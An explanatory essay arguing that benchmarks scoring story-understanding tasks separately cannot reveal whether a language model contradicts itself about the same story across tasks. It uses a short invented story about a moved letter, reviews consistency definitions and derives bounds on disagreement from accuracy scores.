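# Why isolated-task benchmarks do not show whether a language model keeps a consistent story world across tasks

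## The claim and the terms it depends on

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a language model understands stories. A benchmark is a fixed set of texts and tasks with a rule for scoring the model's output. Most benchmarks score one kind of task at a time, such as answering questions about a novel, summarising a film script or speaking as one of the characters. Critics argue that a model can do well on each task and still contradict itself about the same story from one task to the next. If they are right, good scores on every task would not show that the model keeps one consistent version of events.

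A very short story is enough to see the worry.

> Mara writes to her sister and puts the letter in her desk. She goes out to buy a stamp. While she is away, Tomas comes in looking for a pen and finds the letter. He moves it to the pocket of his coat and tells nobody. He leaves the coat in the hall. An hour later Mara returns with the stamp and goes to the desk.

Suppose a tester gives this story to a language model in three separate conversations, with a different task each time. In the first, the tester asks where the letter is at the end, and the model correctly answers that it is in Tomas's coat. In the second, the tester asks for a summary, and the model writes: "Mara leaves a letter in her desk and goes out for a stamp. Tomas comes in while she is away. The letter is still in the desk when she returns." In the third, the tester has the model play Mara as she comes through the front door,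 and the model says, as Mara, that she saw Tomas put her letter in his coat and wants it back.

The summary contradicts the answer. The role-play agrees with the answer about where the letter is, but it is still wrong because Mara was out buying a stamp and cannot have seen anything. A tester who had only the answer would have no reason to suspect either mistake.

### How the two main kinds of benchmark work

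Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) introduced NarrativeQA, the historical model for question answering about whole books and films, in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*. They collected about 1,570 books and film scripts and matched each with a plot summary from Wikipedia. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then wrote questions and answers from the summaries alone, because people who write questions with the full text in front of them tend to ask about a single sentence and copy the answer from it. The researchers told the workers to imagine that they were testing students who had read the story but not the summary.

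The result was 46,765 questions, about thirty per story, with answers that average fewer than five words. One question is how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*. The answer is "her son", which a reader of the script has to infer from a scene with a baby buggy.

To mark an answer, a program compares its words with those of two human reference answers. Kočiský and colleagues used several standard formulas for this, and also had models rank the candidate answers for a story, with a credit of 1/*r* when the right one came in position *r*. Many later users prefer exact match, which gives credit only for the same string, and F1. If an answer of *m* words shares *c* words with a reference of *n* words, then

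F1 = 2*c* / (*m* + *n*).

If the reference answer is "in Tomas's coat", the answer "Tomas's coat pocket" shares two words with it and scores 4/6, or 0.67, on F1 and 0 on exact match. The answer "in Tomas's desk" is wrong but also scores 0.67 on F1.

*LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) shows this weakness at scale. It ranks seven models on NarrativeQA by various automatic scores and compares those rankings with the rankings from human markers. Exact match and F1 both reached about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LLM judges, which are language models that mark other models' answers, reached between 0.32 and 0.58 when given the plot summary. The margins of error are wide because there were only seven models to rank, but the gap between the LLM judges and the other two measures is large. *PonsRAG* (August 2026), a paper on reading long narratives,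 still reports F1 and exact match on NarrativeQA.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, finds that LLM judges rank story-generating systems much as people do, but that their agreement with people about individual stories is moderate to weak. This limits their use for catching contradictions, which have to be found in individual outputs.

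Whichever marker a benchmark uses, the final score is normally an average over questions, and the mark for each question depends only on that question's references. The task is therefore *isolated*, meaning that the model's answers on other tasks do not affect the score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large multi-task evaluation, included NarrativeQA but gave models the plot summaries instead of the books. It also drew only one random question per story to save money, so nobody could compare two answers about the same story.

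Summarisation benchmarks are built in a similar way. *MovieSum* (Saxena and Keller, 2024) pairs 2,200 film screenplays, averaging 29,000 words, with Wikipedia plot summaries of about 700 words. It scores models with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that the output shares with the reference summary, and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the words by meaning. *S^2tory* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), a paper on summarising scripts, reports the same two measures.

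The faulty summary of Mara's story scores fairly well by such a count. A reference summary might read, "Mara leaves a letter in her desk and goes out for a stamp. Tomas moves the letter to his coat while she is away. She returns and goes to the desk." The reference has 31 words and the model's summary has 30, and they share 24, so the ROUGE score on single words is 48/61, or 0.79. The best system in Lu and colleagues' tests scored 0.46 on full screenplays, though it is much easier to share words with a three-sentence reference. The model's summary loses a few points for leaving out the coat, but it would have lost about as many for leaving out a harmless detail.

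Other measures count facts instead of words. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) defines two of them:

- coverage = key facts of the story that appear in the summary / all key facts of the story
- faithfulness = facts in the summary that the story supports / all facts in the summary

Suppose a marker lists four key facts: Mara puts the letter in the desk, she goes out, Tomas moves the letter to his coat, and she returns. The summary includes three of them, so its coverage is 0.75. It makes roughly five statements, four of them true, so its faithfulness is 0.8. A careful marker would catch the false statement about the desk by checking the summary against the story, which is an improvement on counting words. But neither score takes into account the model's earlier answer that the letter is in the coat.

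The people who build and survey these benchmarks know about this limit. In *NarraBench*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) reviewed 78 benchmarks relevant to narrative and sorted the tasks that narrative theory suggests into 50 kinds. They list as one limitation that their scheme "presupposes task modularity", meaning it assumes that features such as perspective or style can be measured separately from everything else. They concede that this underplays how much the parts of a story depend on one another.

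### Story worlds, situation models and world models

A *story world* is what is true in a story about its people, places, events and states, including how they change. Lu and colleagues give a formal version, limited to characters, that consists of the characters, the events, the states characters can be in, and the transitions between those states. They separate changes that add something, as when a man becomes a knight and keeps his history, from changes that replace something, as when a man moves to another city and loses his old address. The letter's move is a replacement, so once Tomas has picked it up, "the letter is in the desk" is false, even though the sentence saying it was there is still in the text.

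In psychology, a *situation model* is a reader's mental representation of the state of affairs that a text describes, as distinct from a representation of the text itself. Zwaan (2015), in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, traces the idea through the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s and names Walter Kintsch's construction-integration model as its most explicit computational version. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020) set out the three levels of that model in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*. The *surface structure* is the words and syntax. The *textbase* is the set of propositions that the text expresses, with local links between them, such as the link between "it" in "he moves it" and the letter. In the situation model, the reader uses background knowledge to help join the propositions into a coherent whole. A reader with a situation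 model knows that Mara expects to find the letter in the desk, although nothing in her story states this.

Rolf Zwaan and Gabriel Radvansky propose that readers build such a model by representing each event as they take in a clause and connecting it to the events they already have in mind along five dimensions: time, space, the people and objects involved, causation, and motivation. Tomas's search for a pen, for example, connects to Mara's errand in time, because he comes in while she is out, and to her writing through a shared object, the letter. The more an event overlaps with what the reader has in mind, the easier its clause should be to process and the stronger its links should be in long-term memory. Zwaan reports several experiments that support both predictions. The list has no separate dimension for what each character knows, although the mistake in the role-play depends on that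 knowledge.

Readers also have to keep their mental model up to date. *How are mental simulations updated across sentences?* describes four ways to update it, following Radvansky and Jeffrey Zacks. A reader can start a new model when the scene shifts, add a detail to the current one, alter it to fit conflicting information (as when a character who claims to be a vegetarian eats a hamburger), or merge two models that turn out to describe a single event. The error in the summary that leaves the letter in the desk looks like a reader's failure to update the model.

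Situation models can be more or less detailed, and people often get by with a sparse one. Zwaan gives the example of a high jumper who injures his neck jumping over a bar. A listener who has never seen the high jump can correctly answer how he hurt himself ("by jumping over a bar") without picturing the backward leap and the landing on the neck that explain the injury. Zwaan adds that psychologists often ask such questions in their experiments. In 2020, Sugawara and colleagues made a related complaint that most reading tests for machines seemed poorly suited to testing for a situation model at all.

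*World model* is a looser term from AI research. Here it means an internal representation of a situation that a system uses when it answers, predicts or generates. It is easily confused with a story world, but a world model, if there is one, is part of the system that reads the story, while the story world is part of the story itself. Mara's letter is in the coat whether or not any reader notices.

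### The claim and its four premises

The claim comes from *STAGE* (2026), which presents a benchmark with several tasks built on one record of each screenplay. The January 2026 version states that reliance on isolated tasks lets models score highly even when their reading of a story is inconsistent or fragmented. The paper does not define "world model", and at one point uses the phrase for its team's record of each film, which is distinct from both the story and anything inside the model under test. A later version states more cautiously that existing benchmarks often "assess tasks independently, leaving open whether models can track accumulating state".

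Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Separate scores leave agreement between tasks open.** A mark for the answer about the letter and a mark for the summary do not settle whether the answer and the summary agree.
2. **A model can do each task without a representation of the whole story.** To say where the letter is, it may be enough to find the sentence with the coat in it.
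3. **Models do contradict themselves across tasks.** The model that misplaced Mara's letter is invented. The premise is that real ones do the same sort of thing.
4. **Such contradictions tell us about the internal representation.** When the answer and the summary disagree, the reason is that the model has no single, coherent picture of where the letter is.

Test designers must therefore link tasks by asking for the same facts of the same story in different ways and comparing or combining the answers.

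These premises need different kinds of support. Whether separate scores can show that a model's answers agree across tasks depends on how the scores work, and one could decide it without running a model. Finding out whether models contradict themselves requires running them. The premise that each task can be done without the whole story conflicts with the intended design of these benchmarks, since Kočiský and colleagues built NarrativeQA so that success would require understanding the underlying narrative. Moving from contradictory answers to a contradictory representation means inferring a cause from behaviour, which is notoriously hard to justify.

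The conclusion also does not need all four premises. An editor who wants a model's plot summary to match its character notes has a reason to test the two together, whatever is going on inside the model. The premise about internal representation matters for the stronger claim that the model has no consistent story world at all. The January wording could mean either claim, because a model's "reading" of a story could be what it writes about the story or how it represents the story internally as it writes.

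## What it means for a model to be consistent about a story

The model that misplaced Mara's letter gave one location in its answer and another in its summary. To say exactly what went wrong, take a question about the story, such as where the letter is when Mara comes home, and read off the answer that each output gives to it. The two outputs are consistent on that question if both answers can be true of the story together. They contradict each other if both cannot. Over a list of such questions,

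cross-task consistency = questions on which the two outputs give compatible answers / questions on which both outputs give an answer

This definition considers only whether the model's answers match, not whether they are correct or what happens inside the model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses a stronger notion, task-invariance, which also requires the matching answers to come from the same internal source.

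Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form that covers this kind of consistency and many others. Choose a relation R between two inputs and a relation S between the two outputs, and score the pair as

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

The bracket equals 1 if the conditional holds and 0 if it fails, so φ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. For linked tasks, R holds when both prompts concern the same fact of the same story, and S holds when the answers are compatible. If R fails, the pair scores 0 whatever the model writes. A tester therefore has to decide which pairs of prompts concern the same fact, which is often the difficult part with stories.

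Pres and colleagues also distinguish invariance from equivariance. Invariance means the output stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as when a user rewords a question. Equivariance means the output changes in step with the input. If a tester edits Mara's story so that Tomas drops the letter down a well, the letter should be in the well in both the model's answer and its summary.

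### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

Researchers use the word "consistency" to mean many things. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found no commonly agreed definition, and some authors gave none. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) had made much the same complaint in *BECEL*. The table separates cross-task consistency from five related properties.

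| Property | What a tester compares | A failure with Mara's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-task consistency | Answers about one fact from different tasks | The answer has the letter in the coat and the summary has it in the desk |
| Correctness | An answer and the story | The model answers that the letter is in the desk |
| Stability under paraphrase | Answers to two wordings of one question | "Where is the letter?" gets "the coat" and "Where did the letter end up?" gets "the desk" |
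| Stability under repeated sampling | Answers to one prompt, run several times | The model answers "the coat" nine times and "the desk" once |
| Faithfulness | The statements in an output and the source text | The summary has Mara posting the letter |
| Coherence of a single text | The statements within one output | The summary has the letter in the coat and in the desk at the same moment |

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models fill in the same fact when a sentence is paraphrased. It used 328 sentence templates for 38 kinds of fact. For example, a model had to fill the blank after "Seinfeld premiered on" and also after "Seinfeld originally aired on". The most consistent model of the time gave the same answer to both sentences in 61% of such pairs. A model could score 100% on this test and still contradict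 itself about Mara's letter between a summary and an answer to a question, because the test compares only paraphrases.

Repeated sampling matters because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Suppose a model puts the letter in the desk one time in ten, whatever the task. Then 18% of its answer-and-summary pairs will disagree (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but so will 18% of pairs of answers to the same question, so the change of task isn't causing the disagreement. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) run an identical prompt twice and use the result as a baseline, and a test of linked tasks needs the same precaution. Novikova and colleagues add that a high randomness setting can exaggerate inconsistency, since it makes a model pick words it would normally avoid.

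A stable answer can also be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer in all of 15 random samples and in its default response. On science questions, large models made these errors about as often as small ones, but made errors that varied from sample to sample much less often.

Researchers who study summarisation often call faithfulness "factual consistency", so it can be confused with coherence. The summary that leaves the letter in the desk is coherent, because its three sentences don't contradict one another, but it is unfaithful to the story.

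### Where it falls in the survey's taxonomy

Novikova and colleagues limit their survey to consistency of behaviour and divide it into logical and informal kinds, building on the categories in *BECEL*. The logical kinds follow rules of formal logic. Under negation, a model that accepts "the letter is in the coat" should reject "the letter is not in the coat". Under transitivity, a model that puts the letter in the coat and the coat in the hall should put the letter in the hall. Semantic consistency, which Elazar and colleagues tested, requires the same response to inputs that mean the same. The informal kinds include moral consistency, where a model keeps to the same values across situations, and norm consistency, where it applies the same standards to similar cases.

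Consistency across tasks has no category of its own. Semantic consistency comes closest, but its rule covers only inputs with the same meaning, and "Where is the letter?" and "Summarise the story" differ in meaning. Ordinary logic applies once a tester has extracted "the letter is in the coat" from one output and "the letter is in the desk" from the other. Cross-task consistency therefore fits best among the logical kinds, though testers must first turn outputs of different forms into comparable statements. That step can introduce errors, which is probably one reason researchers have favoured yes-or-no questions over summaries.

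The survey's closest example of a comparison across tasks is in an appendix on images. West and colleagues asked models questions about pictures the models had generated. They found that models that could outdo people at generating pictures were regularly inconsistent in their answers.

### Why a model can be consistent and wrong

If the model had said in both its summary and its answer that the letter was in the desk, it would have been wrong both times but still consistent. People use the word in the same way. A reader who skipped the sentence about Tomas's coat would be consistent, because they would give the same mistaken account of the story every time.

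Elazar and colleagues state that consistency does not require correct answers. Their trivial program, which always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact, is 100% consistent and 23% accurate. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) also reports a model that scored 100% for consistency but could not understand language. Human volunteers in the same experiments were less accurate than the models on several tasks but highly consistent.

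Checking for contradictions will therefore miss some errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) demonstrates this with pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If a model accepts both, we know it has made a mistake without doing any arithmetic, but if it accepts only the false claim, there is no contradiction to find. Among false claims that two models both accepted, a contradiction check caught between 30% and 78%, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

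Some measures of agreement count two different wrong answers as agreeing. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) asked models the same questions one at a time and as part of a longer request. It counts two answers as aligned if both are right or both are wrong, so "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" are aligned when the correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE. This rule suits the paper's aim of separating facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but fails to produce in a long answer. In a test of story worlds, though, a model that put Mara's letter in the desk in one output and in the bin in another would count as aligned if both places were wrong.

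### Why shared errors are better evidence than shared right answers

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) argue in *Separating form and meaning* that matching wrong answers are more informative about a model's internal representation than matching right ones. Two separate processes can both reach the right answer because it is right, but they are less likely to make the same mistake by accident.

Matching wrong answers can be much stronger evidence than matching right answers that a model uses one stored version of events for both tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a model locates the letter correctly 90% of the time on each task and that its errors are spread evenly over four wrong places. If both answers come from one stored version, they always match, so both are right 90% of the time and both name the same wrong place 10% of the time. If the model produces the two answers independently,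 both are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and both name the same wrong place 0.25% of the time (4 × 0.025²). One stored version therefore makes a matching right answer only about 1.1 times as likely (0.90/0.81) but a matching wrong answer 40 times as likely (0.10/0.0025).

Ohmer and colleagues applied the idea to languages. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge whether pairs of English sentences meant the same, then translate the task into German and do it again. The model repeated 89% of its right answers in German and 67% of its wrong ones. When it did the English version twice, it repeated 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, so its errors were not random guesses. The researchers conclude that the model had reached at least some of its right answers separately in each language. Their later paper, *From Form(s) to Meaning*, found the same pattern with English paraphrases and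 with open questions about topics such as Olympic medals and company headquarters.

These figures describe a model from 2023, and neither paper compares different tasks about a story. The yes-or-no format also weakens the argument, because each question has only one wrong answer, so any two errors on the same item must match. If the example had one wrong place instead of four, its ratio would drop from 40 to 10.

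A bigger problem is that some mistakes are more likely than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. Separate models share no internal state, so something else must produce these matches. In Mara's story, the likely mistake is to put the letter in the desk, which comes first in the text and is where Mara goes at the end. If two independent processes each made this mistake 60% of the time, both would make it 36% of the time. One stored version with the same error rate would make the match only 1.7 times as likely (0.60/0.36). If a model put the letter inside a piano in both outputs, that would be far better evidence of one stored version, because no piano appears in the story.

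Models share some kinds of error less often. Tan and colleagues found that when one model made a self-consistent error on a question, a second model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Their measure was stricter than the one Kim and colleagues used, and their questions had no fixed options. A fair test on stories would compare how often one model repeats its errors across tasks with how often different models make the same errors. Even if the first rate were clearly higher, the cause would remain uncertain. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, found that models can answer very consistently across languages without storing the fact in a form those languages share.

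### When different answers are compatible

Two answers can differ without contradicting each other. If a story puts a letter in Tomas's coat and the coat in the hall, the letter is both "in the coat" and "in the hall". Elazar and colleagues likewise treat two different cities as contradictory answers about where someone was born, but not a city and its country. They also leave out facts with several right answers, such as which countries border Greece. A tester should be equally careful with "Who handled the letter?" if Mara and Tomas both did, since either name is correct.

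Facts that change during the story need a time attached. The letter is in the desk when Mara goes out and in the coat when she comes back. A summary that opens with Mara putting the letter in her desk is compatible with an answer that puts it in the coat at the end. "Where is the letter when Mara returns?" is therefore a better test question than "Where is the letter?", which doesn't specify a time.

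The letter is in the coat, but Mara thinks it is in the desk, so a model should give different answers to "Where is the letter?" and "Where does Mara think the letter is?" If it answers "the coat" both times, a program that compares the wording will report perfect agreement, even though the model is wrong about Mara's belief.

An unreliable narrator makes it harder to tell whether a model's output describes what the narrator claims or what happened in the story. Suppose Tomas narrates the story and insists that he never touched the letter, but in the last line it falls out of his pocket. A model can consistently say both "Tomas says he never touched the letter" and "Tomas took the letter", because the first statement only reports his claim. The model contradicts itself if it states as fact both that Tomas never touched the letter and that he took it. Without that last line, and with only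 a few hints against Tomas, careful readers might disagree about whether he took it.

The original story also leaves open whether Tomas reads the letter and why he takes it. If a model says in one conversation that he reads it and in another that he does not, the answers contradict each other, but it is misleading to count this as a failure to keep track of the story. Only the text could make answers from separate conversations agree, and the text does not settle whether he reads it. The fault in each answer is that it claims more than the text supports. If the model can see its earlier answer, one can reasonably expect it to stick to that answer.

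Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, studied how often summaries run into this difficulty. The title refers to the film *Inception*, which ends before the audience can see whether a spinning top falls over. They sort statements in summaries into supported, unsupported and ambiguous, with a fourth label for pure commentary, and they identify four sources of ambiguity. Mara's story could produce all of them:

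- **Wording:** "Tomas steals the letter." The text has him move it and tell nobody, which some readers would call stealing.
- **Detail:** "Tomas hangs his coat in the hall." The text has him leave it there.
- **Causation:** "Tomas looks for a pen and ends up with Mara's letter." This skips how he came to have it.
- **Explicit:** "Mara discovers that the letter is gone." The text implies this but stops before she opens the desk.

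Wording was the most common source of ambiguity in summaries by language models, and making things explicit was the least common. Most of the ambiguity therefore came from how the models wrote their summaries, not from what the storytellers intended. Human summaries were ambiguous too. All three annotators agreed on whether the story supported a statement for 76% of statements in human summaries and 73% in model summaries, which is not a significant difference.

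Some of that disagreement was annotator error, but Subbiah and colleagues also showed that ambiguity contributes to it. When they had a model write some statements to be ambiguous and others to be clear, the annotators agreed on 27% of the ambiguous ones and 56% of the clear ones. A benchmark that labels every pair of outputs either "consistent" or "contradictory" will therefore record some differences of interpretation as contradictions. A third category for ambiguous pairs would avoid this.

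Omissions are easier to handle in principle. The summary "Mara leaves a letter in her desk, buys a stamp and comes home" has low coverage because it omits that Tomas took the letter, but it contradicts nothing. It may still mislead, because someone who reads only the summary will assume that the letter is in the desk. Subbiah and colleagues found that some people accept such gaps as reasonable abbreviation, while others feel that they change what happened.

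If omissions aren't counted, a model can also score well by saying very little. Pres and colleagues warn that training for consistency may make a model cautious enough to do this. A model that answered "it is unclear" to every question about Mara's letter would never contradict itself. A consistency score should therefore be reported with the share of questions on which both outputs gave a definite answer, and with a separate score for correctness.

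### The conditions for a contradiction

Two incompatible answers count as a contradiction about the story world only if they meet four conditions:

1. They concern the same fact, at a level of detail where only one answer can be true.
2. They concern the same point in the story, or two points between which the fact does not change.
3. They take the same viewpoint, whether that is what happens in the story, what a character believes or what a narrator claims.
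4. The text settles the matter, either by stating it or by giving evidence that leaves no reasonable doubt.

The model's answer and summary about Mara's letter meet all four. Both concern where the letter is at the end, both present the location as fact, and the text puts the letter in Tomas's coat. The mistake in the role-play, where Mara claims to have seen Tomas take the letter, is harder to catch because the answer is not about what she knows. To expose it by comparing outputs, a tester would have to add another linked task, asking the model whether Mara knows where her letter is as she comes through the door. If the model says she does not, it has contradicted its role-play.

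## Why separate task scores leave consistency undetermined

Under the first premise, a model's scores on two separate tasks do not determine whether its answers agree. Suppose a longer version of Mara's story contains ten facts that can be tested with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the letter is still in the desk when she comes home. The model answers questions about all ten and also writes a summary that mentions all ten. It gets nine right each time, so it scores 90% on both tasks.

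From a score of 90% on each task, we can tell that the model got one of the ten facts wrong each time, but not which one. If it was wrong about the letter in both the summary and its answers, the two outputs agree on all ten facts, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If it was wrong about the letter in the summary and about the stamp in its answers, the outputs disagree on two facts. The same pair of scores can therefore occur when the outputs disagree on none of the facts or on 20% of them, and with a longer list, the share can also fall in between.

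### The limits that two scores set

Call the two accuracies *a* and *b*. The share of facts that the model gets right in both tasks can't be higher than the lower of the two scores. To find the smallest possible share, count the mistakes. The model gets 1 − *a* of the facts wrong in one task and 1 − *b* wrong in the other. If it never makes a mistake about the same fact twice, the mistakes affect (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of the facts, which leaves *a* + *b* − 1 right in both. If that number is negative, some mistakes have to overlap, and the smallest share is zero. So

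max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share right in both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

Two yes-or-no answers differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If *j* is the share right in both, then *a* − *j* of the facts are right only in the first task and *b* − *j* only in the second, so the disagreement is *a* + *b* − 2*j*. Putting in the largest and smallest values of *j* gives

|*a* − *b*| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(*a* + *b*, 2 − *a* − *b*)

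Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) derived the corresponding limits on agreement in *Beyond accuracy* to compare the mistakes of image-recognition programs with those of people.

If a model scores 60% on each of two tasks that test the same facts, its answers can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 80% of those facts. The two tables below show these extremes for ten yes-or-no facts. In the first, the model makes the same four mistakes in both tasks, so its answers never disagree.

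| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Summary | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Same answer? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the second, the mistakes fall on different facts.

| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
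| Questions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Summary | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Same answer? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

A benchmark that scores the tasks separately would report 60% and 60% in both cases. Yet one model gives the same account in both tasks, with the same four errors, while the other contradicts itself on eight of the ten facts.

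Unequal scores do prove some mismatch. In *NovelQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions about long novels, human readers scored 90 out of 100 when they wrote their own answers and 97 out of 100 when they chose from a list. If both rounds used the same 100 questions, the readers got between 87 and 90 right in both rounds and between 7 and 13 right in only one.

Most questions about stories are open-ended, so two wrong answers can also differ. Only the facts that are right in both tasks now have to match (assuming each has one right answer), and the upper limit becomes

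disagreement ≤ min(1, 2 − *a* − *b*)

If the two scores add up to 100% or more, the limit on disagreement is the same for open-ended answers as for yes-or-no answers, because in the worst case the model never gets the same fact wrong in both tasks. Open-ended answers have a higher limit only when the scores add up to less than 100%. At 40% on each task, yes-or-no answers can disagree on at most 80% of the facts, but open-ended answers can disagree on all of them.

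Open-ended answers also make a difference at higher scores, because two wrong answers to the same question can differ. The four facts that the model got wrong in both tasks in the first table could now be four contradictions. Even a full list of which facts the model got right in each task would then not show how often it agreed with itself. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) gives an idea of how often two wrong answers differ, though it compares models rather than tasks. When two models both got a multiple-choice question about a picture wrong, they chose different wrong options in 26% to 36% of cases.

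With more tasks, the range gets wider. Suppose a model scores 90% on each of four tasks about the same facts. If it misses the same facts in every task, it gets 90% of the facts right in all four. If it never misses the same fact in more than one task, its mistakes affect 40% of the facts, so it gets 60% right in all four. If mistakes in one task are independent of mistakes in the others, it gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, right in all four.

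Equal scores can hide large differences in answers, at least between models. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared many models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Pairs of models that each scored above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. The prompts were fixed and the models answered without random sampling, so run-to-run variation does not explain the differences. These figures do not estimate one model's consistency across tasks, because a single model may well repeat more of its own mistakes from task to task than two models share. They do show that the overlap between real answers can fall well inside the range the scores allow, not only near its upper end.

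### The objection that accuracy is enough

A defender of separate scores can point out that they leave less room for inconsistency as models improve. Two outputs can disagree about a fact only if at least one of them is wrong, so a model that makes almost no mistakes will almost never contradict itself.

| Score on every task | Most that two tasks can disagree | Smallest share right in all four tasks | Share right in all four if mistakes are independent |
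|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% | 41% |
| 90% | 20% | 60% | 66% |
| 95% | 10% | 80% | 81% |
| 99% | 2% | 96% | 96% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

This objection is correct when scores are high. If two tasks cover the same facts and a model scores 99% on both, a separate consistency test can add very little. Separate scores leave much about consistency undetermined at 60%, less at 90% and almost nothing at 99%.

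*Accurate, yet inconsistent?* reports an apparent counterexample. A model trained to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question was right 94.7% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the question and the sentence, keeping the labels that showed which was which, the model gave the same verdict in only 55.4% of cases. But the paper reports the model's accuracy only for the original order. If the model was also about 94.7% accurate on the pairs used for the swap in their original order, the limits above put its accuracy in the swapped order between 50% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. The model would then be inconsistent because it was accurate on only one of the two versions, as the objection predicts.

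A model can agree with itself on nearly all facts and still contradict itself in many stories. Suppose it scores 99% on each of two tasks and makes its mistakes at random. It will disagree with itself on about 2% of yes-or-no facts. If each story has fifty such facts, that averages about one disagreement per story, and about 63% of stories will contain at least one. Whether this matters depends on the use, but an editor of a murder mystery would probably care about a single contradiction over who the murderer is.

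The objection also depends on a score of 99% meaning that 99% of the answers were right. In the January 2026 version of *STAGE*, the model answers each question five times and gets credit if any of the five answers is correct. A model could score 100% while giving four wrong answers to every question, so a perfect score would not rule out the model contradicting itself on every question. Marking errors also weaken the link between a high score and consistent answers.

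Finally, matching right answers are weak evidence about a model's internal representation, as Ohmer and colleagues argued. Two unconnected systems that are each right 99% of the time will agree on about 98% of yes-or-no facts. Geirhos and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here the expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so κ is 0 for two independent systems and 1 for two that always succeed and fail together. In the tables of ten facts, κ is 1 for the model that repeats its mistakes and −0.67 for the other. When both scores are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) gives the intuitive reason that there are no errors to compare. The objection therefore supports using separate scores as evidence that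 a model's answers agree, but not as evidence of why they agree.

### Why high scores on different facts are not enough

The objection holds only if the tasks cover the same facts, and benchmark tasks rarely do. Suppose each of two tasks covers 100 facts, but only 20 facts appear in both, so a tester can compare the model's answers only on those 20. A model that scores 90% on each task makes ten mistakes in each. If the ten mistakes from one task fall on half of the shared facts and the ten from the other task fall on the other half, the model contradicts itself on all 20. If all the mistakes fall on other facts, it contradicts itself on none of the shared facts.

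In general, if two tasks are the same size, the scores are high and a share *s* of each task's facts also appears in the other, disagreement on the shared facts can reach

min(1, (2 − *a* − *b*) / *s*)

With complete overlap, *s* is 1 and the earlier limit applies. With an overlap of one tenth, the answers on the two tasks can disagree on up to 20% of the shared facts even when both scores are 99%.

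When two tasks test no facts in common, even perfect scores on both do not show whether a model is consistent across them. Suppose a question test asks only where Mara's letter is at the end, and a second test has the model explain only why she went out. A model could answer both perfectly without revealing where it would have put the letter if the second task had required it to say. Its cross-task consistency, measured as the share of comparable answers that match, would be undefined because there are no comparable answers.

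Tasks based on the same story may not test the same facts. *∞Bench* (2024) sets summaries, open questions and multiple-choice questions on the same novels, with the names of key characters and other entities changed. One of its example questions is "How much money in total did A spend on lunch?" Hardly any summary of a novel would include the answer. The tasks also have separate scores. *ChatQA 2* (2024), which uses the benchmark, lists ROUGE for summaries, F1 for open answers and exact match for multiple choice.

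*STAGE* builds its tasks on one record of each film. Its January version scores summaries on the events they cover, but it leaves events out of the score for the knowledge graph, a map of the film's characters, places and other entities and the relations between them. So although the two tasks share a record, a model can do well on both without any single fact being scored in both.

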